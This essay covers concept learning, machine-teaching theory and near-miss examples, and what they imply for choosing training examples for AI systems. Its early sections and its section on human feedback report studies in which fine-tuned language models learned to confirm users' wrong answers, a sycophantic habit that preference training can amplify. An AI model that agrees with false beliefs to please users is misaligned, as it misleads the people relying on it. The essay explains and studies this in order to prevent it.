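# What the cognitive science of concept learning implies for choosing examples to teach AI systems

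## What does it mean to teach a concept by examples?

In concept learning, a person, an animal or a machine learns to sort cases into those that belong to a group and those that do not. A child learns "dog" in this way, and a medical student learns what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. In both cases the teacher mostly points at instances instead of reciting a definition. A positive example is a case the teacher labels as belonging to the concept, and a negative example is one the teacher labels as not belonging. Psychologists have studied how people learn from such cases for about a century. Computer scientists have added machine teaching, a theory of which training examples will bring a learner to a target when the teacher knows both the target and how the learner learns.

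Like the parent and the radiologist, developers of AI systems teach by example because they can recognise what they want more easily than they can define it. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the technique to problems that are hard to specify because people often cannot put their preferences into words. Examples and judgements stand in for the missing definition, but they never replace it completely.

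### One set of examples, two concepts

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that helps people check their arithmetic. The developer writes conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer and the chatbot agrees. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) includes one from a real training set. The user thinks that the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 (the largest number that divides both) is 32. The assistant praises the user's reasoning, works through the steps and confirms the answer.

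Every sentence of that reply is fine, but a set of such conversations fits the concepts "agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user" equally well. The two concepts lead to different replies only when a user is wrong, and the set contains no such user. Adding a thousand more conversations of the same kind would not rule out either concept.

The problem is general, and a little counting shows how bad it is. Take a world with only twenty possible cases, each of which either belongs to the concept or does not. A teacher who labels fifteen of them leaves five open, and those five can go either way, so 2⁵ = 32 different concepts still fit everything the learner has seen. The term for this set of survivors is the version space. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write it as

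$$VS(D) = \{\theta \in \Theta : \theta \text{ is consistent with } D\}$$

where D is the set of examples and Θ is the list of concepts that the learner is able to consider at all. If Θ contains every possible grouping, only a label on every case shrinks the version space to one, and conversations with a chatbot have no last case. So the learner has to bring something of its own, either a shorter list of candidates or a preference among them. If the list held nothing but the two chatbot rules, one conversation with a mistaken user would settle the matter. (The smallest number of examples that suffices for the hardest concept on the list is its teaching dimension.)

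In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built the original version of this training set and used it to train Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google. In some of the conversations the user asked for a greatest common divisor, and in the others the user proposed a correct one. Training improved the model's mathematics, even on a related operation that was not in the data. It also made the model more likely to confirm users' wrong answers about divisors, other mathematics and, to a lesser degree, capital cities and medicine. The team counted only questions that the model answered correctly when a user asked them plainly, so ignorance does not explain why it confirmed wrong answers. The size of the effect varied a good deal between training runs.

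Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used the same recipe on several larger open models, with only about twenty training conversations. Afterwards, the models agreed with mistaken users 77.6% of the time on average. That average excludes runs where training failed to produce this habit, so it doesn't measure how often training produces it.

An obvious fix is to add negative examples. Azarbal and colleagues added conversations in which the assistant corrects users who are wrong about capital cities, but the model still agreed with users who were wrong about divisors. Only corrections from the same area of mathematics prevented this. In terms of the version space, the result is unsurprising, because the rule "Agree with the user, except about capital cities" fits both the original examples and the added ones.

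### Rules, prototypes and exemplars

If examples alone do not determine which concept a learner acquires, the result also depends on what the learner stores and how it compares new cases with what it has stored. Psychologists have three main accounts of how people do this, and each implies different advice for teachers.

On the rule account, a concept is a short definition, such as "a closed figure with three straight sides". The learner tries out candidate rules and drops those that an example contradicts. The account fits best when one feature determines whether something belongs to the concept. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) reviews evidence that people need only a few examples when a feature such as colour determines the answer. On this view, a good example eliminates rival rules, and its typicality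 hardly matters. For the chatbot, a good example would include a user who is wrong, ideally in a conversation that otherwise resembles one with a user who is right.

The prototype account starts from the fact that people see some members of a category as more typical than others. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, people judged a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. On this account, learners store a summary of the central or most typical case, the prototype, and judge a new case by how similar it is to that summary. Good examples are then clear and typical, because they give the learner an accurate prototype, while a run of odd cases distorts it. A teacher who followed this advice would show the chatbot straightforward corrections of obvious mistakes, and would leave out cases where the user is half right or save them for later.

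According to the exemplar account, people store individual cases rather than a summary, and compare each new case with all of them. The best-known version is the Generalized Context Model, which Zhu and colleagues suggest as a model of a geology student who learns to sort rocks from samples. In its simplest form, the chance that the student calls a new rock igneous is its total similarity to the stored igneous samples, divided by its total similarity to all the stored samples. If those totals are 3 for igneous and 4 overall, the student says "igneous" three times in four. Each stored case affects how similar cases are classified, so good examples cover the full range of cases, including borderline ones. Where there are no examples, the most similar stored cases determine the answer, even if they are not very similar. This account fits the agreeable chatbot rather well, because the stored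 case most similar to a mistaken user is a user who was right.

The accounts differ most on borderline cases, which are valuable examples if people learn rules or exemplars but risky ones if they learn prototypes. More than one account could be correct. In the dual-process theories that Russin and colleagues discuss, people have two systems, one that tests explicit hypotheses and one that learns slowly by trial and error when no simple rule is available.

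### How developers teach AI systems

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using enormous quantities of writing. They then turn it into an assistant through further steps, together called "post-training". People teach the model in a few ways during these steps.

A demonstration is an answer that somebody has written for the model to copy. Training on demonstrations raises the probability of each successive word of the written answer. In concept-learning terms, demonstrations are only positive examples. A rating is a score for a single answer, such as four out of five. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Preference pairs also include an answer for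 the model to avoid, but because the judgement is only relative, the preferred answer may still be bad.

To learn from pairs, a developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

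where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Say that a reply which corrects the user's mistake has reward 2, and a reply which agrees with the mistake has reward 1. Then e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, and people will prefer the correction with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. With equal rewards the choice is a coin flip, and with a gap of 3 the better answer wins about 95% of the time.

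Only the difference between two rewards affects which choice is predicted, so we can never learn the absolute level of a reward from preference pairs. Rewards of 102 and 101, for example, predict exactly the same choices as 2 and 1. This is another case of underdetermination, but a harmless one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt also lead to the same best behaviour in the standard training problem.

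Nobody can look up the hidden scores, so developers train a second network to estimate them. This is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training adjusts it to make the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

small on average, where y_w is the answer that the person preferred and y_l the one that lost. A reward model that puts the winner one point ahead incurs a loss of about 0.31 on that pair, and one that puts it a point behind incurs 1.31. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

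This process can produce the agreeable chatbot in two ways. First, the raters may prefer agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that does damage. If training optimizes the reward only weakly, agreement with false beliefs rises when answers that agree with mistaken users score higher on average than answers that correct them. If training optimizes it more strongly, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough. Second, the chatbot can become agreeable even if no rater is biased. If the pairs include no mistaken users, a reward for truth and a reward for agreement may explain the raters' judgements equally well.

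Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the reinforcement-learning problem above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Because Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

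$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to the prompt, q(y) is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, and g(y) is the logarithm of their ratio. β sets how strongly the reference constrains the model, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. For each pair, the loss measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, and penalises the model when the difference is small or negative. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and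 lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

All of these methods change the network's parameters, or weights. Russin and colleagues call this in-weight learning, and contrast it with in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, a large language model given the pairs "strawberry, red" and "banana, yellow", followed by "plum", will usually name the plum's colour. What it learned from the examples is lost once they leave the prompt. The same system may therefore learn in two rather different ways, and advice on choosing examples for one may not suit the other.

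### Which examples, and in what order

Whoever the pupil is, the teacher must choose which examples to show and in what order. Choosing the examples includes deciding on typical and borderline cases, the mix of positive and negative examples, and how closely the positive and negative ones should resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues distinguish batch learners, which take in the whole set at once and so are unaffected by order, from sequential learners, which update as they go. People are sequential learners, and so are neural networks under the usual training method, which adjusts the weights a little after each small group of examples.

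Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have begun to ask psychologists for help with human feedback. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, is based on the concern that human judges introduce systematic errors into training, through causes such as limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Its questions include whether developers should give more weight to judgements that raters make with confidence, and whether raters do better if they talk a case over first. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, has invited applications on these questions. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 conference, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that cognitive science has so far had little influence on how companies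 build frontier systems. One of their four organising questions is what human feedback signals measure.

Both documents concentrate on errors of judgement, which do occur. But the conversations about greatest common divisors contained none: every user was right and every confirmation was true. The model still learned to agree with people who were wrong, because the conversations included no examples of users making mistakes.

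## What is the smallest set of examples that can teach a concept?

A few well-chosen conversations might have fixed the agreeable chatbot, and machine-teaching theory asks how few examples a teacher could get away with.

The simplest case is a threshold on a line. Suppose every chatbot reply has a rudeness score between 0 and 1, and replies are unacceptable from some score upwards. The form of the concept is given, so the learner only has to find the threshold. Zhu and colleagues compare three ways to find it. In the first, the learner receives n random replies with correct labels. The threshold must lie between the rudest acceptable reply and the mildest unacceptable one. Neighbouring scores are about 1/n apart, so the error is about 1/n, and reducing it to 0.001 takes roughly a thousand examples. In the second, the learner picks its own queries and can test the middle of the remaining interval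 each time. Each answer halves the interval, so the error falls as 1/2ⁿ and ten queries are enough to reach about 0.001.

A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.6 needs only two examples, a reply at 0.5995 labelled acceptable and one at 0.6005 labelled unacceptable. The teacher can make the result as accurate as they like by moving the two examples closer together. Two are enough because the teacher, unlike the learner, does not have to search for the boundary. People do not always teach this way. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) describes one task in which no human teacher started at the boundary.

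### Counting the examples

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a general measure. A teaching set for a concept c is a set of labelled examples that leaves c alone in the version space. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts C is

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

where 𝒯(c) contains every teaching set for c and |T| is the number of examples in T. The minimum finds the cheapest way to teach one concept, and the maximum picks out the concept for which even the cheapest way is expensive.

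A conjunction, which is a list of conditions that must all hold, makes a good worked case. Say that a shop wants to teach a program its refund rule. Each request has five features: whether the item is used, whether there is a receipt, whether the customer bought it online, whether they paid by card, and whether they are returning it within thirty days. The true rule is "unused, with a receipt, within thirty days". A conjunction can require each feature, require its absence or ignore it, so the learner starts with 3⁵ = 243 candidate rules. Five of the 32 possible requests are enough to single out the right one:

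| Used | Receipt | Online | Card | Within 30 days | Refund? | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 32 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 8 |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | 4 |
| no | no | no | no | yes | no | 2 |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |

The two refunds differ in both irrelevant features, so no surviving rule can mention either of them. Each refusal is a near miss that differs from the first refund in one relevant feature, which proves that the feature matters. Goldman and Kearns show that the smallest set that teaches a conjunction with r relevant features out of n has min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. Irrelevant features therefore add at most one example, however many there are. If the shop recorded a hundred features and three of them mattered, the teacher would still need only five examples.

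Rectangles work in a similar way. If the concept is a range of acceptable values on each of two scales, the teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples and one negative example just outside each of the four sides. That makes six examples, or 2 + 2d for d scales. The teacher needs all four negative examples because each can stop only one side from moving outwards.

Some simple concepts take many examples to teach. If the program also considers the rule "never refund anything", teaching that rule takes all 32 possible requests. For each request, there is a conjunction that names all five features and grants a refund in that case alone, and the teacher can rule it out only by showing that request as a refusal. Adding this one rule therefore raises the teaching dimension of the class from 6 to 32. The number is this high because the program must learn the rule exactly. A program that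 wrongly grants one of the 32 requests is nearly right but has not learned the rule. The VC dimension of a class governs how many random examples a learner needs to be approximately right, and Goldman and Kearns note that it is 1 for a class made up of "never" and the single-case rules.

The agreeable chatbot's exception for capital cities raises the same problem. If a learner seriously considers that any subject might have an exception, the teacher has to rule out exceptions one subject at a time.

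Finding the smallest teaching set can also be hard. Each example eliminates some wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A greedy teacher, who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong concepts, produces a set that exceeds the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor. For some classes, even the smallest set is impractically large. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that formulas of modest size, built only from "and" and "or", can require exponentially many examples.

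### The best set depends on the learner

So far the learner has kept every concept that fits. Most machine learners instead settle on one answer by minimizing some quantity, and the teacher has to plan for that. Zhu and colleagues write the general problem on two levels:

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{Cost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \text{Learn}(D)$$

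The lower level is the learner's ordinary training rule, which turns a set of examples D into a model θ̂. At the upper level, the teacher chooses D to bring θ̂ close to the target while keeping Cost low, with η setting the weight on Cost. The teaching dimension is a special case in which Learn returns the version space, Cost counts the examples, and Risk is infinite unless the target is the only concept left in it.

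The effort of learning from a set of examples can be measured by how similar they are instead of how many there are. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, Zhu (2013) considers a learner on the threshold task that has trouble telling similar items apart, and sets the effort at c/ε for two examples a distance ε apart. The teacher then minimizes log ε + c/ε, which is smallest at ε = c. With c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.6, the best examples move out to 0.55 and 0.65.

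The best teaching set also depends on what the learner already believes. In another of Zhu's cases, the learner must estimate how often three outcomes occur, and the true shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. The learner begins as if it had already seen ten examples, split 6, 3 and 1. With a moderate penalty for each example the teacher uses, the best teaching set has ten examples, split 0, 2 and 8. It moves the learner's average estimate to 30%, 25% and 45%, whereas a sample matching the true shares, split 1, 3 and 6, would move it to 35%, 30% and 35%. A teaching set therefore has to make up for the learner's starting beliefs, even if that makes it unrepresentative.

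Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, worked out the numbers for three standard methods. Each fits a list of weights θ by minimizing its total loss on the examples plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², that pulls the weights towards zero. They differ in the loss. Ridge regression predicts a number and uses squared error. A support vector machine (SVM) sorts cases into two groups and penalizes any case that is not clearly on the correct side. Logistic regression also sorts cases, using the same loss that trains a reward model on preference pairs. For versions without a constant term, Liu and Zhu's results are as follows, with θ* for the target weights:

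| Learner | Examples to teach the exact weights | If λ‖θ*‖² = 2 | Examples to teach only the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 | not applicable |
| SVM | λ‖θ*‖², rounded up | 2 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785, rounded up | 8 | 1 |

The number of features does not appear in the table, so a target with a thousand weights takes no more examples than a target with two, provided ‖θ*‖ is the same. Teaching the boundary takes fewer examples than teaching the weights because doubling or halving every weight does not move the boundary, so the teacher can aim for weights small enough that one example overcomes the penalty. For logistic regression, the eight examples are eight copies of the same item.

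Even the advice to teach near the boundary depends on the learner. On a continuous line, a learner that keeps every threshold consistent with two examples will never narrow them down to one, however close together the examples are. An SVM with a constant term places the boundary halfway between the examples, so it learns the right threshold whenever they lie at equal distances on either side of it, however large those distances are. Replies at 0.3 and 0.9 teach it a threshold of 0.6 as exactly as replies at 0.5995 and 0.6005 do.

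A teacher who has the wrong learner in mind can do worse than one who uses no theory at all. For example, a ridge regression learner with a single weight computes xy/(x² + λ) from one example. If the target weight is 1, the correct label at x = 1 is y = 1. When λ = 1, the penalty shrinks the learner's answer to 1/2, but the teacher can correct for this by giving the label y = 2, which produces exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same example given to a learner with λ = 2 produces 2/3. If λ were 0, the false label would produce 2, while the correct label would produce the target of 1.

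### Learners that know they are being taught

The refund program could learn the rule from fewer examples if it took into account that a teacher had picked them. After the two refunds in the table, eight rules still fit. Both items were unused, had a receipt and came back in time, while the other two features varied. If the receipt were irrelevant, the teacher would have varied that too. A learner that reasons this way chooses the strictest of the eight rules, which requires all three shared features and is the right one, so the teacher can leave out the three refusals.

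Zilles, Lange and colleagues prove in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011) that two examples are enough to teach any conjunction, no matter how many features there are, when both sides reason this way. They also define a recursive teaching dimension. Teacher and learner each find the concepts that need the fewest examples, set them aside, and recalculate how many examples are needed to distinguish each remaining concept from the others left. They repeat this until no concepts remain. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples needed for the concepts set aside at any stage. When several concepts fit the examples, the learner picks the one that was set aside last.

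Suppose a class contains "never refund anything" and 32 rules that each refund exactly one case. Recursive teaching removes the single-case rules first, since one positive example identifies each of them. "Never" then has no rivals to rule out, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1, while the ordinary one is 32. It is natural enough for a learner to conclude "never", because a helpful teacher would have shown a case to refund if there were one.

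Two parties who coordinate this closely could pass coded messages instead of teaching. They could number all the concepts and all the cases, and agree that case 17 stands for concept 17. One example would then convey any concept, whatever the example's label. On the threshold task, Zhu notes, a single item placed exactly at the boundary could serve as a code for the threshold. Every class would have a teaching dimension of 1 under such a scheme, so the dimension would not measure how hard its concepts are. A human teacher also could not use the code without knowing the machine's numbering.

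Goldman and Kearns exclude codes by requiring a teaching set to work on every learner whose answers fit the examples. This requirement also excludes the sensible inference about the receipt. Zilles and colleagues discuss a looser test, due to Goldman and Mathias, in which adding correctly labelled examples must not change the learner's answer. The numbering scheme fails this test, because a learner shown cases 17 and 4 no longer knows which concept is meant. The refund learner passes, because more correctly labelled refunds and refusals don't change the strictest rule that fits. The recursive scheme also passes.

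The learner can still pick up an irrelevant condition when no teacher chose the examples. If the two refunds had come from old files, and both customers happened to have shopped online, the program would have added "bought online" to its rule.

### What the teacher has to know

These savings rest on two large assumptions: that the teacher knows the target exactly, and that the teacher knows how the learner learns.

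The first fits a geologist with rock samples better than it fits a developer with a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues allow for teachers who recognise every case correctly but cannot write the concept down. But a teacher who can recognise cases may still not know exactly where the boundary runs. Suppose the true rudeness threshold is 0.65 and the teacher believes it is 0.6. The tight pair around 0.6 would teach the wrong threshold to three decimal places, because the teacher would mislabel the higher example. A pair at 0.3 and 0.9 would be labelled correctly.

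One way around this is to train the teachers on tasks where the best examples are known. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a machine could use an analogy to explain what a good teaching set looks like. For example, to teach a threshold of 0.3, a teacher would show a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) applies this idea to robots that learn from rewards. It solves the two-level problem to find the best data for a practice skill, then tests whether guidance based on those data helps people teach better, including when they teach a different skill.

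Zhu himself calls the second assumption strong. If the teacher of a ridge regression learner does not know λ, no finite set of examples teaches the target exactly, although the teacher can work out λ by testing the learner between lessons. In general, no single set is perfect for several different learners, so a dataset that is perfect for one model may not be perfect for the next. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) had 800 lay people teach the regions of a coloured map to one of two simple algorithms. The participants were not told how the algorithm worked, but they could watch its map change after each example. The researchers had tried more complex algorithms but dropped them because these needed many more examples. Even the simplest algorithms were hard at first for people unfamiliar with machine learning.

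### Language models as learners

Recent work has begun to apply these ideas to language models and the networks underlying them. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) is about teaching networks that use attention, the core mechanism of today's language models. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) makes the language model the teacher and scores each of its choices as a fraction of the score an ideal teacher's best choice would get.

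Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, study language models as learners. Classical theory assumes that a learner can always tell whether an example fits a concept, but language models sometimes get this wrong. If a learner rules out every concept that seems to conflict with an example, a single error about the right concept eliminates it permanently. If each check has a 10% chance of error, the right concept survives ten examples with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A more careful learner picks the concept that seems to fit the most examples. Telle and colleagues prove that extra examples never hurt this learner in the worst case, as long as errors are equally likely for every concept and less than 50% likely.

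The teacher should then prefer examples that the learner can check reliably. Suppose the target is "numbers ending in 7" and the teacher wants to rule out "prime numbers". Showing 27 as a positive example works only if the learner notices that 27 is not prime. Showing 13 as a negative example is safer, because few learners would doubt that 13 is prime.

To see whether this matters in practice, the team tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning set to the minimum. The concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 among the numbers up to 1,000. The team first measured how often the model misjudged whether one number divides another. Then they gave it a single number that only one of the five divides, and asked which one. For numbers on which it rarely made divisibility errors, the model chose the wrong concept less than 10% of the time, and often never. For the other numbers,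 it was often wrong more than half the time. When given one positive and one negative example instead, the model made more mistakes overall, and its divisibility errors predicted them less well.

The effect is large, but the task is closer to division than to concept learning, since the prompt listed all five candidate concepts. The team chose a weak model because stronger ones made almost no mistakes on these checks. To measure the model's errors, the team asked it about 5,000 pairs of numbers twenty times each, which took 100,000 queries for a class of five concepts. A developer who wants to teach a chatbot when to disagree has no list of the concepts it might learn instead, and so cannot measure its errors this way.

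## When do near misses teach better than other examples?

The refund program learned which conditions mattered from three refusals, each differing from a refund in one relevant feature. The idea of teaching with such near misses goes back to Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT whose 1970 program learned to recognise simple structures made of toy blocks.

### Winston's arch

*Vision and Description* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes the program's lesson on arches. The program turns each scene into a network whose nodes represent blocks and whose links represent relations between them, such as support and contact. Before the lesson, it can already recognise these relations and has descriptions of tables, towers and a few other structures.

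The first scene shows two upright posts with a brick lying across them. The teacher labels it an arch, and the program stores the network under that name. The program has not yet marked any part of the network as necessary or forbidden.

In the second scene, the posts touch. The program compares this scene with everything in its memory, finds that the stored arch is the closest match, and tentatively classifies the scene as an arch. The teacher says it is not one. Because the scene differs from the stored arch mainly in the contact between the posts, the program adds a "rejection pointer" to that relation. From then on, it will not classify a structure as an arch if the posts touch.

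The third scene is also a negative example, in which the posts do not support the top block. The description already included support, but only as something that happened to be true of the first scene. The program now adds an "enforcement pointer", which makes support required.

The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so Winston's program has to loosen its description. It looks for the smallest class it already has that contains both shapes, which is "prism", rather than creating the narrower class "brick or wedge". If the teacher then showed an arch with a pyramid on top, the program would have to move up to "object", the class of all bodies. How far it generalizes from one example depends on which classes it had before the lesson.

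After four scenes, the learned description of an arch is a prism held up by two upright blocks that do not touch. Minsky and Papert admit that this is not quite an adult's idea of an arch, since it does not explicitly include a passage or a hole. They also point out that a child could reach much the same description without a teacher, because playing with a toy car can show how to label the examples. A child who wants an interesting obstacle for the car will find that the first and fourth structures work well, the second is impossible and the third is too easy.

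### Why one difference is better than several

Winston's program could learn from any positive example, however unusual, but from a negative example only if it was a near miss. *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System* (Barnwell, 2018), a thesis that Winston supervised, describes this asymmetry. It arises because a positive example shows that none of its differences from the program's current model matters, while a negative example shows only that at least one of them does.

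The refund rule shows how a refusal teaches less when the request fails on more conditions. After the two refunds, eight rules still fit, because each of three conditions (unused, with a receipt, within thirty days) may or may not be required. If the next example is a refusal that differs from the first refund only in lacking a receipt, it eliminates the four rules that do not require a receipt, and four remain. If the item is also used, the refusal eliminates only the two rules that require neither condition, and six remain. If the request fails on all three conditions, seven rules remain, and the program has learned only that the shop does not refund everything.

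In general, when a rule is a list of conditions, a negative example that differs from a positive one in k of the features still in question eliminates 1/2ᵏ of the remaining rules. With one difference that is half of them, and with ten it is fewer than one in a thousand. For positive examples, by contrast, each additional difference halves the number of rules that survive. A teacher should therefore choose positive examples that differ a lot from each other and negative examples that differ very little from a positive one.

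A negative example that differs from a positive one in several ways can teach a learner a false requirement. *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) describes a program that at first treats every difference between a positive and a negative example as important. When the positive example was an arch with a wedge on top, and the negative one had a brick on top and touching posts, the program inferred that every arch needs a wedge. The program drops any requirement that a positive example fails to meet, so it corrected this error when it was shown an arch with a brick on top. Varied positive examples can thus correct errors caused by a poorly matched negative one.

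### Programs that find their own near misses

Winston's method requires the teacher to understand how the program represents a scene in order to know which change it will register as a single difference. The 2010 program reduces this burden by searching its own memory. When it receives a new example, it looks for a very similar stored example with the opposite label and compares the two.

McLure and colleagues tested this on 44 sketches, including arches, triangles and bridges, along with "false arches" and other lookalikes. When the program relied on similarity alone, it classified 79% correctly, and nearly all its errors came from accepting lookalikes. When it also used near misses, it classified 86% correctly. Wrong acceptances fell from eight to two, but wrong rejections rose from one to four because some of its new rules were too strict. The net gain was three sketches, so the change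 in the type of error is more informative than the change in accuracy.

McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) describe a later version, ALIGN, in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*. ALIGN can also keep several descriptions of one concept, which is useful when the concept's members fall into distinct groups. It retrieves up to three similar examples from memory and treats a pair as a near miss if the labels differ and the similarity is above a set threshold. Whatever is true only of the positive example becomes a possible requirement, and whatever is true only of the negative one becomes a possible ground for rejection. As ALIGN merges similar positive examples into a general description, it discards the conditions that do not hold for all of them.

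The team compared ALIGN with a version that had no near-miss analysis. One test used ten each of isthmuses, peninsulas, straits, bays, archipelagos and islands, which people had circled on maps from a strategy game. With each program at its best similarity threshold, ALIGN classified 77% correctly and the other version 62%. These categories suit the method because an isthmus and a strait have nearly the same shape, with land and water swapped. On a set of 44 sketches, where the program had to choose one of six labels or none, the version without near-miss analysis got 55% right and ALIGN did 7% better.

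A teacher can also find a near miss by questioning the learner, whose mistakes can show which near miss it needs. Barnwell's program, STUDENT, learns concepts such as revenge from short English sentences. Three positive examples taught it that revenge means one person harming another, who then harms the first. The teacher then asked whether it would still be revenge if the second person caused the harm by accident, and STUDENT answered yes. The teacher labelled that sentence as a negative example, and STUDENT stopped accepting accidental harm as revenge.

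### What people learn from contrast

People learn better from pairs of objects in the same category than from pairs in different categories. *Classification with positive and negative equivalence constraints* (Hammer, Hertz and colleagues, 2007) describes a series of experiments in which participants saw pairs of objects and were told only whether the two belonged to the same category or to different ones. The researchers chose the pairs so that both kinds carried the same amount of information. Participants used the same-category pairs intuitively and fairly efficiently, but found the different-category pairs much less useful.

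*Category learning from equivalence constraints* (2009) compared same-category and different-category pairs in a simple task where a rule determined the categories. With same-category pairs, participants were quick and reasonably accurate, and they all performed at a similar level. With different-category pairs, some participants were quick and highly accurate, but many did not find a strategy that worked. When the researchers explained how to use the different-category pairs, everyone reached a high level. The same instruction made no difference to how people used same-category pairs. Different-category pairs could therefore support more accurate learning, but many people needed to be told how to use them.

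Young children have more trouble learning from pairs of objects that belong to different categories. In *The development of category learning strategies* (2009), the objects had four features, two of which determined the category. Children aged 6 to 9½ learned from same-category pairs as well as older children and adults did. They failed to learn the categories when they saw only different-category pairs, although these pairs were just as informative and the older groups learned from them.

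This preference may be a sensible adaptation to ordinary life. According to the analysis in *Comparison processes in category learning* (2008), comparing two members of one category is far more informative in most everyday situations than comparing members of two categories. One reason, suggested by the count of refund rules, is that two objects of different kinds, such as a dog and a teapot, usually differ in so many ways that the contrast rules out almost nothing. Near misses are rare unless somebody selects them, so people get little practice learning from them.

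The other half of the advice, that positive examples should vary, also has some support. Thibaut and Witt (2015), in *Young children's learning of relational categories*, taught 42-month-old children a new word for the relation between a cutting tool and the thing it cuts. Children who saw similar pairs, such as a knife with a watermelon and another knife with an orange, then applied the word at random. Children who saw dissimilar pairs, such as an axe with a tree and a saw with a log, applied it to the right relation. Variety helped only when the children already knew which objects went together, so it helped them generalize a relation they could recognize in each pair.

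### When the learner misses the difference

A near miss works only if the learner finds the difference, and to find it the learner must first match up the parts of the two cases. Psychologists call this matching "structural alignment". Smith and Gentner (2014) argue in *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories* that near misses are similar enough for even children and novices to align easily, and that few other differences then compete for attention. They cite Gick and Paterson's 1992 experiments as evidence that comparing such cases improves learning.

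An experiment by Kurtz and Gentner, also described by Smith and Gentner, varied how easily two examples could be aligned while keeping the difference between them the same. Participants looked for an error in a drawing of a skeleton while comparing it with a correct one. They found the error faster when both skeletons faced the same way than when the correct one was mirror-reversed, which made the bones harder to match.

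Many important distinctions do not come in such convenient pairs. Smith and Gentner therefore used only moderately similar cases to study how people distinguish positive feedback systems, in which a change reinforces itself, from negative ones, in which a change triggers an opposing change. Participants compared cases of the two kinds, listed the differences and then classified new cases. Those who aligned the cases before listing differences noticed different kinds of differences from those who did not, and the kinds people noticed predicted how well they classified. The second finding is a correlation, so it may partly reflect that some participants understood the systems better from the start.

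Even when two examples are well aligned, learners may miss the decisive feature if it is hard to see. *Impact of feature saliency on visual category learning* (Hammer, 2015) reviews experiments in which children and adults decided which objects shared a name. Adults relied on the objects' function, even when differences in shape were more noticeable. Children relied on whichever feature varied most noticeably, and kept relying on it in a later task where shape and function were equally noticeable. A child who sees two objects with different names may therefore attribute the different names to the wrong feature.

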